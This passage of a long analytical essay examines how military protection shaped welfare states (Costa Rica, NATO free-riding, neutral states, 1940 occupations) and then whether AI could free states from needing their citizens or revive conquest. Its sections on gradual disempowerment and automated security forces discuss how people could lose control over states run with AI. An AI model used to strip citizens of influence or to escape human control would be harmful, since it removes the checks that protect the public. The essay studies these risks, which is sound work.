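Costa Rica's Central American neighbours make up more than 80 percent of the synthetic country. Several of them later had long civil wars, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap had already opened in the 1950s and 1960s, before most of that fighting. The estimate also covers the combined effect of a package of changes, including a new constitution and large social programmes.

Savings on the army can explain only a little of the growth in social spending. Security took 14 percent of the government's budget in 1948, and the whole budget was about 9 percent of GDP in 1950, so eliminating all spending on soldiers and police would have freed roughly 1.3 percent of GDP. Spending on health, education and infrastructure rose from 2.6 percent of GDP in 1950 to 13.4 percent in 1974. The security budget could have paid for about an eighth of that increase, and most of the rest came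 from growth in total government spending.

Abarca and Ramírez-Varas think the lack of an army helped Costa Rica more by removing a means of staging a coup than by saving money. Business leaders and landowners who disliked the reforms supported the attempts to overthrow Figueres, but they had no Costa Rican army to turn to. In much of Latin America, a government that built up its army against foreign enemies also armed its most dangerous opponents at home. Because Costa Rica was under protection, it could do without an army and avoid this risk.

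### Why small allies spend less

In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, Norway 3.9 percent, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that such differences arise because, when an alliance deters attacks on all its members, each member benefits from forces that the others pay for. Their explanation does not assume that small countries are less responsible than large ones.

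They illustrated the argument with two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice as many people, people in both countries want defence equally, and a unit of defence costs 20 (the numbers are invented). Little Atlantis values the Dth unit at 60 − D, so on its own it would buy 40 units. Big Atlantis values the same unit at 2 × (60 − D), because twice as many people benefit, so on its own it would buy 50.

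When they become allies, Big Atlantis still buys 50 units. Another unit would be worth only 10 to Little Atlantis but cost 20, so Little Atlantis buys none. The alliance would do best with about 53 units, so it also ends up with slightly too little defence.

Real alliances are less lopsided because many forces serve national purposes as well as common ones. Portugal, for example, spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defence in 1964, while it was fighting a colonial war in Angola. Across 14 NATO members that year, countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49.

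That correlation is weak evidence of free-riding, because the United States also had military commitments all over the world. In *Free-riding in alliances*, Plümper and Neumayer (2015) instead measured how much each ally's spending grew between 1956 and 1988 when American and Soviet spending grew. Most allies responded less than one for one, which Plümper and Neumayer count as free-riding, but the smallest allies did not free-ride more than the middle-sized ones. With Portugal excluded, allies close to the Soviet bloc free-rode less than those further away.

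A study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, summarised in PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, also found little evidence that small members free-ride. A country with a low defence budget may not be free-riding. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that countries that cooperate on defence spend less mainly because they produce security more efficiently.

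A protected state's fear of abandonment seems to affect its military spending more than its size does. West Germany hosted around 250,000 American troops and was still one of NATO's biggest spenders, according to E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* In the 1970s the United States was much more successful at pressing South Korea to arm than at pressing Japan, whose economy was twenty-five times larger. South Korea and West Germany had hostile armies on their land borders, so a threat to withdraw American troops frightened them more than it did Japan, which was protected by the sea.

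Japan's constitution of 1947 renounces war, and from 1976 the government kept defence spending to about 1 percent of national product. But Japan's welfare state was also small for decades, with public social spending at only about 11 percent of GDP in 1990. Social spending has since risen to about 25 percent, largely because the population aged. Savings on defence cannot explain the increase, because defence spending stayed near 1 percent for most of that time.

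### The price of protection

Protectors usually want something in return. *Regional hierarchy* (Lake, 2009) uses the idea of a social contract to describe relations between strong and weak states as an exchange, in which the strong state supplies security and order and the weak one accepts some of its authority. Figueres's dealings with Washington fit this description well, since Costa Rica got help against Somoza but had to stop trying to overthrow neighbouring governments.

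Lake measures a state's subordination to the United States by factors such as American bases on its territory, the link between its currency and the dollar, and its dependence on American trade. In an analysis of many countries, he found that subordinate states spent significantly less of their GDP on defence than others. Some of these states may have had less to fear. A Caribbean island, for example, had little reason to prepare for a Soviet invasion, whatever its relationship with Washington.

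A protector may also interfere with the policies that protection was supposed to make possible. Lake's *Indirect Rule* describes arrangements in which a group inside the weaker country adopts the policies the stronger country prefers in exchange for its support. In 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, which had been redistributing land. In Costa Rica, Figueres expanded social programmes in the same years and survived. He was an anti-communist who had persecuted the left, which probably made his reforms much easier for Washington to accept.

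### Neutral states that armed themselves

Switzerland, Sweden and Finland built substantial armed forces during the Cold War. They had no formal allies, except that a treaty obliged Finland to consult the Soviet Union. Sweden spent around 4 percent of its output on defence in the early 1960s, more than Denmark, and had one of Europe's largest air forces. The Swedish parliament also approved a generous new pension system in 1959. Finland trained most of its young men as conscripts, which kept its defence budget low but took up much of their time.

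Switzerland's first national pension grew out of military preparation. In 1940 the government set up a system of payroll contributions to replace the wages of mobilised soldiers, and from 1948 it used the same system to collect contributions for old-age pensions.

The table compares these countries with states under American protection. The defence figures are for 2014, before most of Europe began to rearm. The figures for current NATO members come from NATO (2025).

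| | Position in the Cold War | Defence, 2014 (% of GDP) | Public social spending, 2021–24 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | American protection, no army | none | 12.6 |
| Iceland | NATO, no army | none | 19.2 |
| Japan | American guarantee | about 1 | 24.7 |
| Denmark | NATO | 1.2 | 26.4 |
| Norway | NATO | 1.5 | 24.1 |
| Switzerland | Armed neutral | about 0.7 | 16.0 |
| Sweden | Armed neutral | 1.1 | 26.1 |
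| Finland | Armed neutral | 1.5 | 31.4 |
| United States | Protector | 3.7 | 19.8 |

Finland, which joined NATO only in 2023, has the largest public welfare state of the nine. Costa Rica and Iceland, which have no armies, spend less on public welfare than all the others except Switzerland. (The Swiss figure leaves out private pensions and health insurance, and OECD's *Social spending* puts private social spending there at around 11 to 13 percent of GDP.) Costa Rica is poorer than the others and Iceland's population is fairly young, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of protection. But protection was clearly neither necessary nor sufficient for a large welfare state.

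The political scientist Peter Katzenstein offered a different explanation in *Small States in World Markets* (1985). Small rich countries depended on trade and could not shut out foreign competition without ruining themselves, so they kept their markets open and used social insurance and wage bargains between unions, employers and the government to compensate people who lost from trade. Of the seven such countries he studied, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway belonged to NATO, while Austria, Sweden and Switzerland were neutral.

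If Katzenstein is right, much of what looks like surplus welfare in these countries helped make them rich by keeping voters willing to accept the economy that produced the wealth. It would then be a mistake to count the whole social budget as a loss of power.

Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018) argue in *The Theory of Shelter* that small states cannot rely on domestic arrangements alone and need political, economic and societal shelter provided by larger states and international organisations. Political shelter includes military and diplomatic help, and economic shelter includes loans and access to markets. Societal shelter covers the ideas and knowledge that a small population cannot produce alone.

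Iceland had a good deal of all three. It joined NATO in 1949 without an army, and American forces operated a base there from 1951. In the 1970s, Iceland used the base as leverage in a fishing dispute with Britain, another NATO member. It threatened to close the base, and Britain eventually accepted most of its demands.

But Iceland could not make the United States stay. American forces left in 2006, and when Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, the Federal Reserve lent dollars to Denmark, Norway and Sweden but not to Iceland. In *Shelter Theory and Iceland*, Thorhallsson describes this as desertion by the country's main ally. Iceland borrowed from the IMF and its Nordic neighbours instead, and its welfare state survived.

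### Denmark and the Baltic states in 1940

The welfare states compared above all survived the Cold War, so counting only them would make small states look safer than they were. In 1940, several similar states lost their independence.

Denmark's defeat in 1940 is weaker evidence than it first seems that military competition puts welfare-oriented states at a disadvantage, because no great power had promised to defend the country. Denmark had passed major social reforms in 1933 and kept a small army. It was neutral and had signed a non-aggression treaty with Germany in 1939. German troops invaded on 9 April 1940, and the government surrendered within hours.

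Germany's better-armed neighbours also fell within weeks. Belgium had mobilised about 600,000 men, far more than Denmark could have raised, but held out for only eighteen days. France, a great power, lasted six weeks. A larger Danish army might have made Germany hesitate, since Germany mainly wanted Denmark as a route to Norway. But with four million people, Denmark needed an ally to stop the German army, and no feasible cut in social spending would have made up for the lack of one.

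Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are poor examples of states that chose welfare over power, because all three had authoritarian governments and conscript armies. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide the region. The Soviet Union then forced the Baltic governments to accept military bases and gave them ultimatums in June 1940. They gave in without a war, and the Soviet Union annexed them that August.

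The secret agreement also placed Finland in the Soviet sphere. Finland refused the Soviet demands and fought for 105 days in the winter of 1939–1940. It lost about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence. Finland's survival is the best evidence from 1940 that a small state's own military effort can save it, although Finland also had forests, deep snow and no Soviet garrisons inside its borders.

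Other neutrals survived partly because they were armed and partly because they were useful to Germany. Switzerland had mobilised about a tenth of its population, but Germany also benefited from its banks and railway tunnels. Sweden sold Germany iron ore and let German soldiers cross its territory.

Denmark recovered its independence in 1945 because other countries defeated Germany, while the Baltic states did not recover theirs until 1991. Denmark, Norway and the Baltic states had learned from being occupied in 1940 that a small state needs allies. Denmark and Norway gave up neutrality, joined NATO in 1949 and went on to build much larger welfare states. The Baltic states joined NATO in 2004.

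### Did American protection pay for Europe's welfare states?

Critics often say that Europeans could afford generous welfare only because Americans paid for their defence. An opinion piece in Brussels Signal (2025) argues that Austria, for example, would need to spend about 4 percent of GDP to have a serious army, and could do so only by cutting other spending. The increase, about 3 percentage points of GDP, would equal less than a tenth of what Austria spends on social programmes.

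Based on the figures in Olson and Zeckhauser, Canada and the European members of NATO together spent 5.6 percent of their national product on defence in 1964, while the United States spent 9 percent. Matching the American level would have taken another 3.4 percent of their national product. The gap was 2.3 percentage points by 2014 and about 1 point in 2025.

Matching the American percentage would not have replaced American protection, however, because the United States had a larger economy than all its allies combined. Replacing half of the American defence budget in 1964 would have cost the allies nearly 7 percent of their national product. Public social spending in 17 rich countries averaged only 7.9 percent of GDP in 1960, according to the OECD. American protection could therefore have made a very large difference to what European governments could afford at the time.

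The claim is much weaker for Europe's welfare states today. Replacing the entire American defence budget in 2025, including spending in Asia, would have cost Europe and Canada about 3.5 percent of GDP. Social benefits in the European Union came to 27.3 percent of GDP in 2024, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus social spending rises in GDP share but falls in absolute terms* (2025). Even on the extreme assumption that all American defence spending would need replacing, protection was worth about an eighth of the social budget.

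Welfare spending also grew by more than any saving on defence. Social spending in 17 OECD countries rose by 10 percentage points between 1960 and 2000, while defence spending by Canada and NATO's European members fell by only about 4 points between 1964 and 2014. American defence spending fell by more than 5 points, but the United States did not develop a public welfare state as large as those in Europe.

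### Trust in American protection in 2026

The NATO treaty commits each member to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but lets it respond with "such action as it deems necessary". Small members therefore depend on what they expect an American president to do. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, declined to rule out military or economic pressure to acquire Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. He has since hinted that the United States might leave the alliance, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. In 2026 he wrote that his country "needs nothing from NATO", as Middle East Online reported.

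Allies have responded by spending more. Canada and NATO's European members expect to spend 2.53 percent of GDP on defence in 2026, according to *Defence Spending* (2026), a survey by the Estonian research centre ICDS. They will supply 42.7 percent of NATO's total spending, up from 30.3 percent in 2021. Japan decided in 2022 to raise its defence spending to 2 percent of GDP.

Governments may still believe in American protection despite these increases. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have been reason enough to rearm, and the United States has demanded higher spending, so some governments may be spending more to keep its support. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, argue that allies cut their military spending only when they receive signals of reassurance. If they are right, hostile remarks can raise defence budgets even if the treaty stays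 in force.

Defence spending still varies greatly with distance from Russia. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia plan to spend around 5 percent of GDP in 2026, while ten allies will spend only slightly more than 2 percent. Denmark spent an estimated 3.2 percent in 2025, nearly three times its share in 2014. To help pay for the increase, its government abolished a public holiday so that Danes would work and pay tax for one more day each year.

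## Whether AI separates national power from citizens

Denmark abolished a public holiday to help pay for its armed forces because its defence budget depends on Danes going to work. Decoupling means that a state's power depends less on the health, skill, work and consent of its citizens. Citizens supply a state with taxes, soldiers, skilled work and cooperation, which they can withdraw by refusing orders or rebelling. AI could replace some of these contributions much sooner than others.

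### Do states serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens largely because they cannot function without them. Citizens control governments most obviously through elections, but governments also rely on taxpayers, who mostly pay without being forced, on officials, who use their judgement in applying the law, and on police, who might disobey. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police.

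Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens could lose influence over the state without an AI rebelling or a politician planning to seize power. In their account, ministries replace officials with AI because it is cheaper, and armies adopt it because their rivals do. Each replacement removes someone the government had a reason to keep content. In the milder outcome they describe, people live comfortably and still vote but have little influence over what the state does. In the worse one, people struggle to afford food and energy in a rich economy, and the state treats them as a nuisance.

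In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue more narrowly that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits, or can threaten those in charge. If AI did nearly all the work, a government would earn no return on schools, so it would have no financial reason to pay human teachers, even if parents still wanted them.

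History only partly supports this account, since unions and elections probably did more than military need to expand the welfare state. But unions get much of their strength from the threat of a strike, which works only if somebody needs the strikers' labor.

Pensions are harder to explain, because they go mostly to people who neither work nor fight. States pay them partly because workers expect to grow old, so a pension is also a promise to people the state still needs. Rich democracies also support people with severe lifelong disabilities, who may never work. This shows that a state can look after people it does not need, at least when they are a small minority with relatives who vote and work.

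### Taxpayers and the labour share

Taxes on labour are the largest source of revenue for many governments. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have a formula for the most that such taxes could raise, which appears in Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of income, labour taxes can raise at most 46 percent of GDP. The limit falls to 9.5 percent if workers receive 10 percent of income, and to about 1 percent if they receive 1 percent. A government of normal size would have to get most of its money from other sources long before workers' share fell that low.

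American workers still receive a far larger share of income than that, but their share is falling. Pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share is on course to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that a different official measure was also at a record low.

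Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls, if profits rise faster. A falling share is also weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by New York Federal Reserve economists on Liberty Street Economics, puts the share at around 63 percent for much of the late twentieth century and dates its long decline to the early 2000s. The latest fall, of 1.6 percentage points since before the pandemic, resembles those that followed earlier recessions.

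Customs duties and sales taxes also complicate the figures, because they count as income in the economy but go to neither workers nor owners. From early 2015 to early 2026 these taxes rose by 87 percent and wages by 68 percent, according to ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken excludes these taxes and finds no fall in labour's share between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, though Prakken expects AI agents to lower it eventually.

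The labour share is an imperfect guide to decoupling because it measures what workers are paid, not how much anyone needs them. Being needed helps people only if they can threaten to stop cooperating. Between about 1790 and 1830, British factories could not run without workers, yet real wages stagnated while output per worker grew quickly. Irwin and colleagues attribute this to the workers' lack of bargaining power.

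### What oil did to governments

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government depends largely on rents, such as profits from selling oil abroad. According to rentier-state theory, a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. The ruler then has less reason to share power, because citizens have less to withhold from the government.

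Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with oil may be autocratic for reasons that predate the oil. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself as its resource income changed and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to prevent democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the answer depends on the period. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers.

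Their explanation is persuasive, because the theory is about governments that have oil money, and few had it before the 1970s. But many of the countries that became democratic after 1980 were in Latin America and eastern Europe, where the Cold War and its end also mattered.

If AI works like oil, its political effect depends largely on who collects the income. A government that cannot tax AI companies still needs its other taxpayers, but one that owns the companies or taxes them heavily may not. The finding also concerns autocracies that stayed autocratic, so it is weak evidence about whether an established democracy would break down.

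Norway suggests that AI need not separate national power from citizens. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil in 1969, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway differs from countries like the Congo in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. Norway is also only a partial test, since oil supplies about 30 percent of the state's revenue and most of the rest comes from an economy that depends on Norwegians' labor.

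Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer comparison. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each then had one autocrat for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. These figures are hard to reconcile with Irwin and colleagues' claim that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

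The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, oil money did not by itself determine how Omanis fared, because their ruler still had reason to fear them even though he had little need of their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still protect citizens after AI, because a government with automated surveillance and armed drones could detect and defeat most revolts.

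### Drones and soldiers

The war in Ukraine is the best current test of whether machines can replace soldiers, and so far they have replaced them only in part. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending partly on the pilot's skill.

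Ukraine remained badly short of soldiers. It lowered the age of mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million men were wanted for avoiding mobilisation. If its drones could hold trenches, the government would have little reason to look for these men. Drones probably let Ukraine hold its lines with fewer soldiers, but they also created work for pilots, technicians and factory workers. Most of these drones had human pilots, so the war is weaker evidence about weapons that can find and attack targets on their own.

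The United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth said that "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars", and that armed forces need a system built to adapt. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

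The plan changes the kind of soldiers the Pentagon wants, but it is less clear whether it changes how many. The memo directs the services to set up career fields for robotics, and Hegseth promised career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters". None of the milestones Vincent reports is a cut in troops.

Even a large cut in the size of armies might not hurt citizens by itself. Welfare states kept growing when armies shrank after 1970, though governments then still needed their former conscripts as workers and taxpayers.

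### Who puts the technology to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a reason to think that powerful states will keep needing skilled citizens. In Stanford HAI's interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, Ding says he thinks a country's rise depends more on how well it adapts a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, to many industries than on pioneering a few new ones, as is usually believed. Adapting the technology takes a long time and many people. A factory owner who buys an electric motor needs somebody who can rearrange the machines around it.

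In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding therefore calls for education that produces large numbers of people with engineering skills, according to Wellisz's review, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024). Ding also argues that no country can monopolise a technology as general as AI. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he applies the argument to the rivalry between the United States and China.

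The historical cases behind Ding's argument all involve technologies that could not install themselves. People had to design factories to use electricity, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's accounts and explain to the staff how to use it. The better AI gets at this, the fewer specialists each company needs. Ding's argument should hold longest for work that involves physical equipment, legal responsibility or unwritten knowledge. How long it will hold for other work is an open question that can't be settled from the history of electricity.

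Even if Ding is right, the argument applies to only some people. A state that needs a million engineers has a reason to run good schools and universities, since it cannot know in advance which children will become engineers. It has no similar reason to pay for the care of people with dementia, so Ding's argument supports instrumental welfare but not surplus welfare.

Governments and families may also stop investing in skills before machines can replace skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to do the work of an accountant in ten years has less reason to train as one now, and the resulting shortage of accountants encourages companies to automate sooner. A government could weaken itself by cutting university funding because of a mistaken forecast.

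### People who can refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power ordered an elite KGB unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament. The hardliners had tanks, but they needed people to carry out their orders, and the unit's officers refused. The coup collapsed within three days.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for human soldiers and police restrains a government in two ways. Soldiers and police can refuse a particular order, as the KGB officers did. And if a government does too much harm to the people it recruits from, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Both restraints weaken as machines replace soldiers and police officers. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it starts.

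Obedient AI is the worst case because it would never refuse an order. A country could require its military AI to refuse unlawful orders, much as it now requires soldiers to. This would keep part of the restraint on the ruler, if the ruler could not quietly replace the system with a more compliant one.

A ruler who automates the police still depends on the people who maintain the machines, supply their power and control their software. These people could also refuse to obey, or take control themselves. But they would be far fewer than today's soldiers and police, so the ruler could afford to pay them very well and watch them closely. Citizens would gain from the ruler's dependence on these people only if some of them took the citizens' side.

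This form of decoupling seems more important than the others, because people who can credibly threaten a government have something to bargain with even if it doesn't need their work. Oman is one example, and governments that built schools after civil wars are another, though they wanted those schools to teach obedience. This form is also the hardest to measure, because nobody publishes regular figures on how many officers would refuse to fire on a crowd.

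### A state that needs one person in a hundred

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, the state's revenue and army depend on only 100,000 of them, who run the AI companies, the power stations and the armed forces. The other 9.9 million could stop work without making the state noticeably weaker. The government gains nothing by harming them, but whatever it spends on them is surplus welfare.

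The law would protect them at first. They would still have property, pensions and the right to sue, and a government that ignored its courts might frighten the companies that pay its taxes. But courts have no army, so if a ruler defied a judgment, somebody among the 100,000 would have to take the court's side, perhaps at considerable risk.

Voting could protect them much better, since 9.9 million people can outvote 100,000, but it works only while leaders who lose elections leave office. In the past, a president who ignored an election had to worry about strikes, mutiny and crowds. In this country, the outcome would depend mainly on whether the automated forces obey whoever lawfully holds the office or a particular person. Voters would do well to settle that while the government still needs them.

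Governments seldom find it easy to abolish benefits that people have come to expect, so habit can preserve a programme for a long time. Personal ties would also help preserve it. If each of the 100,000 had ten close relatives and friends among the rest, and no two of them shared any, a million people would know somebody who mattered to the state, and 8.9 million would not. Both kinds of protection would probably fade if the 100,000 came to live, study and marry mostly among themselves.

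The ruler's own values would matter more than they do now, because fewer people could force the ruler to act against those values. A ruler who cared about the population could keep everyone in comfort, but whether that continued would depend on the next ruler.

It is unclear how likely any country is to reach this point. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under human-level AI as a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome) and thinks AI might instead create great abundance and freedom. A reply to *The Intelligence Curse* objects that its scenario requires AI that can do every job yet stays safely under the control of a few organisations. That is a fair point against treating the scenario as the default, but AI that capable would also be dangerous if it were not safely controlled.

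### Taxes on AI use

If revenue from labour taxes dwindles, a government needs another way to pay for schools and pensions. Irwin and colleagues compare seven ways to tax automation. They favour the last, and the ratings below are their own judgements.

| Tax | Based on use | Ease of auditing | Risk to innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher corporate tax | No | High | High |
| Levy on automation that causes layoffs | Yes | Low | Medium |
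| No tax deduction for automation | Yes | Low | Medium |
| Payroll tax reform | No | High | Medium |
| Capital gains or wealth tax | No | Medium | Medium |
| Tax on computing operations | Yes | High | High |
| Token tax | Yes | High | Low |

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Under a 10 percent token tax, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Cloud computing firms would check the token counts, because an AI company might under-report them.

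The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging businesses from using AI. It would therefore work poorly at an advanced stage of decoupling. If people lost most of their income, they would buy fewer AI services, while automated companies trading with one another would pay nothing. Irwin and colleagues accept that an economy in which AI systems also do most of the consuming would need a tax on AI capital. They also list companies that run models on their own machines as an unsolved problem, and say that countries with leading AI companies might try to block the tax.

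A tax on AI would not make citizens necessary to the state again. It may even bring a government closer to the rentier model, since the government would depend on AI companies for revenue much as Oman depends on oil. The tax would pay for welfare only if somebody could make the government spend it that way. Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to pass such taxes early, while they still have reasons to.

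One way to strengthen citizens' claim is to pay them directly. Alaska has used its oil fund to pay residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, during a budget crisis, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Alaskans had no enforceable right to the full dividend, but they could still vote, and the state has kept paying a dividend every year.

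## Whether AI could bring back conquest and the elimination of states

Even if a government no longer needs its citizens, it has less reason to neglect them when no rival can destroy it. Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945, so military competition has since had few chances to remove states that put welfare before power. AI could restore the pressure to put power first if it made taking over another country easier.

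Conquest means taking territory by force in order to keep it. A state that loses all its territory this way is eliminated, but a state can also lose much of its freedom and still exist.

| | Who governs the territory afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest of a whole state | The conqueror | Iraq in Kuwait, 1990 |
| Limited seizure | The conqueror, in one part | Russia in Crimea, 2014 |
| Coercion without occupation | The same government, under threat | American warships in Japan, 1850s |
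| Economic dominance | The same government, dependent on a richer one | Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe, 1930s |

The argument's first premise covers all four, because it speaks of states that subordinate their rivals as well as states that eliminate them.

### Why whole countries stopped disappearing

Zacher (2001) argues in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* that after 1945 states increasingly accepted a norm against changing borders by force. The counts below are Zacher's, and Goettlich (2025) reproduces them in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*.

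| Period | Territorial wars | Wars after which land changed hands | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The fall from about 80 percent to 30 percent is large, but land still changed hands in war about once every five years in the last period, roughly as often as between 1815 and 1917. The risk to any one state fell mainly because there were far more states.

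The best evidence for the norm against conquest is the response to Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in August 1990. The United Nations Security Council declared the annexation void, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out within seven months. But Kuwait had a great deal of oil, so the coalition's members had other reasons to fight.

The political scientist Dan Altman doubts that the norm did much to reduce conquest. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) uses a fuller list of attempts to take territory and finds that attempts on whole states became rare while attempts on parts of states remained common. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, governments have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it, a strategy called the fait accompli. They have increasingly picked places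 with few inhabitants and no garrison. If states had come to think that taking land was wrong, these small seizures should have declined too. Altman concludes that conquest declined because states are avoiding war.

Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts to take territory between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) find that neither the wealth of the land nor the ethnicity of its people explains most of the small seizures, and suggest that governments and ambitious officers often take territory to be seen taking it.

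Nuclear weapons are an obvious reason to avoid war. Nobody has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state, although there have been smaller attacks on such states. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine held more than 1,000 square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region for a time in 2024. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. These weapons can also explain the safety of countries such as Norway, which a nuclear power has promised to defend, but not that of most countries in Africa, where governments agreed to leave one another's borders alone.

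In other explanations, conquest became unprofitable because nationalism made people harder to rule from abroad and because wealth moved from farmland into skills and organisations that an invader might ruin. Liberman (1996) challenges this in *Does Conquest Pay?*, which examines the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. It finds that ruthless invaders could exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate.

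France is the most striking case. Its payments to Germany came to about 37 percent of GDP in 1941 and 1942 and 55.5 percent in 1943, according to *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006). The true shares were lower, since official GDP missed much of the black market. Germany left the Vichy government to raise the money, which it did by taxing, borrowing and printing in roughly equal parts. The historian Alan Milward, cited in the same paper, estimated that Germany's revenue from all the countries it occupied equaled 40 percent of its own tax revenue. But the French economy shrank under the burden, and the occupation lasted only four years, so the case shows that conquest can be profitable during a war, but not whether it remains profitable for longer.

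Coe and Markowitz (2021) ask in *Crude Calculations* why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth would be easy to extract. They attribute this to the conqueror's own productivity. A productive country gives up more income for every worker and machine it sends to war, but it also needs fewer of them to win.

AI could lead governments to resume conquest if they now refrain because war costs too much, but it might not if they refrain because they think conquest is wrong. Altman's evidence makes the cost explanation more likely, and Liberman's suggests that a conqueror who could avoid the cost of the war would still gain from conquest.

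Goettlich adds that a norm can change its scope without disappearing. Between 1815 and 1914, European states conquered much of Africa and Asia but never took territory from one another's colonies, though they came close at Panjdeh in 1885 and Fashoda in 1898. A future norm could likewise protect the powers that have advanced AI from one another while leaving other states open to conquest.

### The front line in Ukraine

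Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was unusual because Russia tried to take an entire country, as RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) notes. Within a month Russia held about 160,000 square kilometres, or 27 percent of Ukraine. By February 2023 it held 17 or 18 percent. Its holdings then grew slowly to about 120,000 square kilometres, or 19 to 20 percent, by February 2026 and have hardly changed since, according to American think-tank data in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *俄控制乌克兰领土降至20%* (2026).

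Sources disagree about which side is now gaining territory. Russia took less than 20 square kilometres in November 2026, according to an AFP analysis reported by the Slovak broadcaster ta3 (*Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky*, 2026). According to a Ukrainian report, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026), Ukraine won back 88 square kilometres that month. Each figure is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the land Russia occupies.

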